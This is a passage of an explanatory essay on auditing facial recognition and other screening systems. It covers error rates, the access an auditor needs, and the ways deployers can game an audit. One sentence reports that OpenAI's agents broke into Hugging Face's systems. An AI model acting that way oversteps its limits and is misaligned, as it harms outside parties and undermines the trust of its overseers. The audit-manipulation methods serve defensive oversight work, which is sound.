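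When targets are rare, checking some unflagged people as well tells an auditor little about the model's sensitivity. The other 40 extremists are somewhere among 950,000 unflagged residents, or about one in 24,000. An auditor who investigated 10,000 of them, at enormous expense and with doubtful legality, would have a 66% chance of finding no extremists at all. By the rule of three, that result would be consistent with as many as 285 missed extremists, so the model's sensitivity could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

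Checking people who scored just below the threshold is more productive than checking other unflagged people, because missed targets should be more common there. It still overlooks targets with low scores. An auditor can also start from targets that somebody else found. If tip-offs from the public exposed 20 extremists and the model had already flagged 12 of them, its sensitivity is around 60%, give or take 21 points. This assumes that the public doesn't tend to report the same kinds of people the model flags. It also requires records of whether each target was screened. GAO had a list of such targets for the airport programme SPOT, but nobody knew whether officers had been watching when those people walked by.

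That leaves the seeded test, in which the auditor provides people whose status is certain.

### The National Physical Laboratory's walkers

The best public example is Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), done for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers together walked past police cameras about 4,000 times, at four deployments in London and one in Cardiff. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and some were teenage police cadets. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after each walk, so the testers knew who had passed the camera and when.

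Flags on the volunteers would have disrupted a real police operation, so the testers kept the volunteers off the live watchlist, saved the video and replayed it later through the same NEC software against their own watchlists. They used about 178,000 custody photographs of other people to count false positives, and added the volunteers' pictures to measure sensitivity.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate, 178,000 pictures | Expected rate, 10,000 pictures |
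|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | below 0.004% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

With the long list, each pass gave the software 17.8 times as many chances to make a mistake as a 10,000-picture list would have, so 4,000 passes were equivalent to about 71,000. There were no false positives at the strictest setting in the table, so the rule of three puts the false positive rate for a 10,000-picture list below about 1 in 24,000. Mansfield writes that the rate at this setting is "identically 0.0" for every demographic group, but a count of zero is not enough to establish that.

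Even 1 in 24,000 is optimistic, because ten walks by one person aren't ten independent trials. A volunteer who resembles someone on the list does so on every walk. Both false positives at 0.62 came from one volunteer, and the twelve at 0.60, recorded with slightly looser face detection, came from seven people. If each volunteer counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 1 in 2,400. The Met's log of live deployments suggests the real rate is far lower than either limit, provided the force recognised its own mistakes.

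The test also provides good evidence about who is falsely flagged at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black and three were white, although Black volunteers had made 29% of the passes and white volunteers 45%.

Sensitivity depended on street conditions as well as the software. At 0.60, with the looser detection settings, the system found 91% of volunteers in thinner crowds and 85% in denser ones. On the busiest day it found 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. In Cardiff the cameras failed in 33-degree heat, and the replacement performed badly until the testers changed the detection settings and replayed the video, which police can't do during a live deployment.

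About 132,000 members of the public also appeared in the footage. The testers discarded every match between these people and the custody photographs because they could not tell which matches were correct.

### One product, 89% or 51%

The laboratory has since reused the footage to test other vendors' software, which makes comparisons fair. National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the software found 89% of the volunteers at a threshold of 55, with one false flag per 5,700 passes against a list of 18,000 pictures. NEC's software found the same share at a threshold of 0.60 with the looser settings, and the laboratory's figures imply that Corsight's made about 40% fewer false flags on a list of the same length. Only three volunteers had a false flag in the Corsight test, so that difference could easily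 be due to chance.

Essex Police use Corsight's software, which Cambridge University researchers tested on the force's own vans. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that 188 actors walked past the cameras during real deployments in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system found 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

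The 38-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The two tests used different cameras and streets, and possibly different versions of the software. The laboratory's replay is better for choosing between vendors because it runs every vendor's software on the same footage. The Cambridge figure is much better evidence of how many wanted people Essex misses, since it came from the system Essex was running.

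The Cambridge test also misidentified six people, four of them Black, although Black actors made up only a quarter of the sample. If errors were unrelated to race, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The researchers called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Their finding is hard to reconcile with Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which says neither study found evidence that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively" misidentifies people.

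### What each kind of access allows

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sorts access by how much of the model an auditor can see. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access includes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, such as logs and documents. For a screening system, outside-the-box access usually matters most, because an auditor can't tell from the weights whether the police stopped the right man.

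| Access | What the auditor can measure | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public totals | Flags per person screened, which is a ceiling on the false positive rate | Precision, unless the deployer counts its errors properly |
| Records requests | Official thresholds, test results, internal warnings | Whatever the deployer withholds or never wrote down |
| Queries to the system | Sensitivity and false positive rate on test cases | What staff do with flags, and which threshold they use |
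| Logs and a sample of flags | Thresholds in use, how often and how fast staff uphold flags | The truth of flags that nobody followed up |
| Power to compel case files | Precision, with bounds, and what happened to the people flagged | Missed targets, and facts that nobody recorded |

Public totals can at least give reason to question a reported result. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays a company announcement that the Essex cameras had scanned 353,000 faces without a false positive since April 2026. At the laboratory's rate for a list of 1,800 pictures, that many scans should produce about six false positives, and the chance of none would be about one in 500. The lists may have been shorter, the software may have been better (the vendor says it has improved), or the false flags may have gone unnoticed. The public can't tell which,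 but an auditor with the logs and the files could find out in an afternoon or two.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) observes that a company running another firm's model typically has the logs but not the weights, while an outside regulator starts with neither and depends on both companies' cooperation. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds that external researchers mostly have to rely on black-box testing.

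In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much extra access helps an auditor by training thousands of small classifiers and simulating auditors with different resources. For estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. For detecting whether a developer had swapped in false answers, access to the internals was decisive. Most real systems are larger than these classifiers, but the result suggests that a regulator should decide what it wants to know before seeking access to the weights.

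Goyal and colleagues also describe how little access an outside investigator may get. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

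### Passing the audit without improving the system

A deployer that dislikes its error rate can change what the auditor sees.

A deployer can use one threshold in the test and another on the streets, which with NEC's software could hide dozens of false matches. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that Mansfield believed the police didn't use the low thresholds that produced the bias. His test could not establish that, because it measured how the software performed at each setting, not which setting the police chose. Even an honest deployer can base its threshold on the wrong test. Essex once promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but the figure came from the test of NEC's software, which Essex doesn't use.

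An auditor can check that the live system is the same version that was tested. Before the test, the deployer gives the auditor a hash of the software and its settings. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The live system then records its hash and threshold with every flag, and the auditor can visit unannounced to confirm that they match those from the test.

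A deployer can also affect which cases the auditor sees, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose that half of 1,000 flags are wrong. Staff complete an outcome form for 90% of the correct flags, because arrests require paperwork, but for only 30% of the wrong ones. The files then contain 450 correct flags and 150 wrong ones, and an auditor who samples from them will report an error share of 25%. If the auditor instead samples from the full list of flags and treats those with missing forms as unresolved, the estimate is a range from 15% to 55%, which includes the true 50%.

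*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a more deliberate case. According to a Reuters investigation, Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches and deleted the ads that appeared, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

To prevent this, the auditor should draw the sample from a log that the deployer can't edit undetected. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry invalidates every later hash. If the deployer sends the latest hash to the auditor every evening, it can't rewrite last month's flags without the auditor being able to detect the change. But the auditor can't use the hashes to detect flags that were never logged or entries that were false when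 staff made them.

Surprise seeded tests let an auditor check both the log and the human reviewers. The auditor arranges for volunteers to walk past the cameras, or for consenting citizens' records to go through a voter check, without telling the staff who handle the flags. The auditor then knows what the log should contain and can see whether reviewers catch mistakes. At the laboratory's rates, the system should recognise listed volunteers in about 79 of 100 passes at a threshold of 0.64, and in about 94 at 0.56. The count therefore gives a rough indication of the threshold in use, though crowds and cameras also affect it. Somebody inside the organisation has to add the volunteers to the list, so a regulator needs legal authority for such a test. Surprise tests are unsafe where armed police respond to the flags.

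### Hiding the questions

Researchers have looked for audits that work even when the audited company cheats. Their standard example is a model that gives one group favourable decisions more often than another. Godinot and colleagues show that a company can conceal this gap with little cheating. With 400 test cases split equally between two groups, changing one answer moves the gap by half a percentage point, so a company one percentage point over the limit needs to change only two answers.

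*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes that the auditor work out in advance which models would be plausible for the task and treat answers that fit none of them as suspicious. Godinot and colleagues note that this works only if the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects. The auditor also needs a good idea of the right answers, which is hard to get when the screening rules are secret.

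The paper's own method hides which answers the auditor checks. The company has to answer, say, 2,000 cases and commit to the answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that keeps the company from learning which ones. By the paper's formula, a company one point over the limit would have to change about 220 of the 2,000 answers to be 95% sure of passing, assuming equal groups. The auditor also plants cases with known answers. If there are 50 of these and the company can't recognise four in five of them, the chance of catching the cheating rises from 18% to 99%.

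The 220 is less reassuring than it looks, because it is a number that is enough for near-certainty and it comes from a cautious formula. A company willing to accept an even chance of passing could change about ten answers, the same proportion as before. Protection is also weak for small groups. In the researchers' test on hate-speech data, where the smaller group was 8% of the cases, the auditor rarely caught the manipulation even with 50 planted cases.

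A deployer can easily hide rare errors. If a system falsely flags 1 in 1,000 people, a test on 10,000 known non-targets produces about ten false flags, and the deployer needs to change only those results to hide them. Keeping the test cases secret doesn't help much if the deployer knows that every flag in the test is a mistake. The auditor has to include many real targets, so that suppressing flags also makes the system appear to miss targets.

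Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, found a weakness that accuracy tests can't detect. Models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals, so a developer can pick the one that gives the answer the developer wants about a particular person. On four standard data sets, including the COMPAS data on defendants, the researchers could reverse the decision on all but one of the individuals they considered by editing a model's parameters, with almost no change in its accuracy.

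An auditor with the training data and code would catch such an edit. A subtler method is to train many acceptable models and keep one that flags the person the developer wants flagged. The code and data are genuine, so the model passes the same inspection. Chou and colleagues conclude that the auditor can catch this only if the developer registered its plan for choosing a model before training any. Their analysis assumes that developers avoid outright lies for fear of penalties, which is a reasonable assumption for a bank but perhaps less so for a secret police force.

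### What stays out of reach

Some flags, such as a prediction about a defendant whom a judge then detains, can't be checked against any fact, and an auditor has to report them as unknown.

An audit also cannot show that the target is just. Certifying the accuracy of Xinjiang's platform would only make it look more legitimate, so the sensible course is for the auditor to decline, or to report precision against the government's stated purpose.

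An auditor can measure how heavily a deployer's choices weigh missed targets against false positives, though not the deployer's motives. Suppose the auditor samples 400 flags that barely passed the threshold and finds that eight (2%) are correct. A deployer that acts on such flags is behaving as though a missed target were at least 49 times as bad as a false positive. People can then debate whether that ratio is reasonable, which depends on what happens to those flagged.

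### Signs of indifference

Other signs appear in ordinary records. Each has an innocent explanation, and there is usually something the auditor can check to test it.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff don't record whether flags were correct | The forms are slow and the team is small | Do they record arrests and other successes? |
| The threshold stays the same after known errors | A stricter one would miss dangerous people | Did anyone estimate both effects before deciding? |
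| Corrections take months | Old software, or a need to guard against fraudulent claims | Does the same office add names just as slowly? |
| Managers reward staff for flags | Flags are easy to count and show who is working | Does a wrong flag count against anyone? |

The auditor checks whether the deployer's failures are one-sided, because a disorganised deployer should do every task badly. The FBI's watchlist included people it shouldn't have and omitted people it should have included, which points to disorganisation. Rite Aid's staff were diligent about adding pictures but not about recording outcomes, which is harder to excuse as disorganisation.

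Essex kept its threshold at 55 after the Cambridge results, for good reasons. It had commissioned both tests itself and paused its deployments after seeing the first. Using estimates of the effect of moving the threshold either way, the police's chief scientific adviser then advised that raising it risked missing dangerous offenders, and that lowering it to 51 would find only 1.7% more people, which was "not necessarily worth" the extra false alarms.

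The national police database is a more difficult case. Police chiefs raised its threshold, then reversed the change a month later. The documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained acknowledge that the stricter setting significantly reduced the bias. They also say that no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches, but a force can report only the mistakes it recognises. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, refused to say which threshold was in use. DIGIT reports that the data protection regulator was disappointed not to have heard about the bias earlier. It also quotes the association of elected police commissioners, who said the lack of proven harm was "more by luck than design".

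In the government's favour, it commissioned the test that found the bias, published the results, bought a replacement algorithm and asked for an inspection. Deployers that are indifferent to false positives don't usually look for them. The reversal still suggests that the police gave them too little weight, since the forces had complained about lost leads and the reversal restored a setting they knew was biased. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database, but it doesn't report how often the algorithm returns the wrong person.
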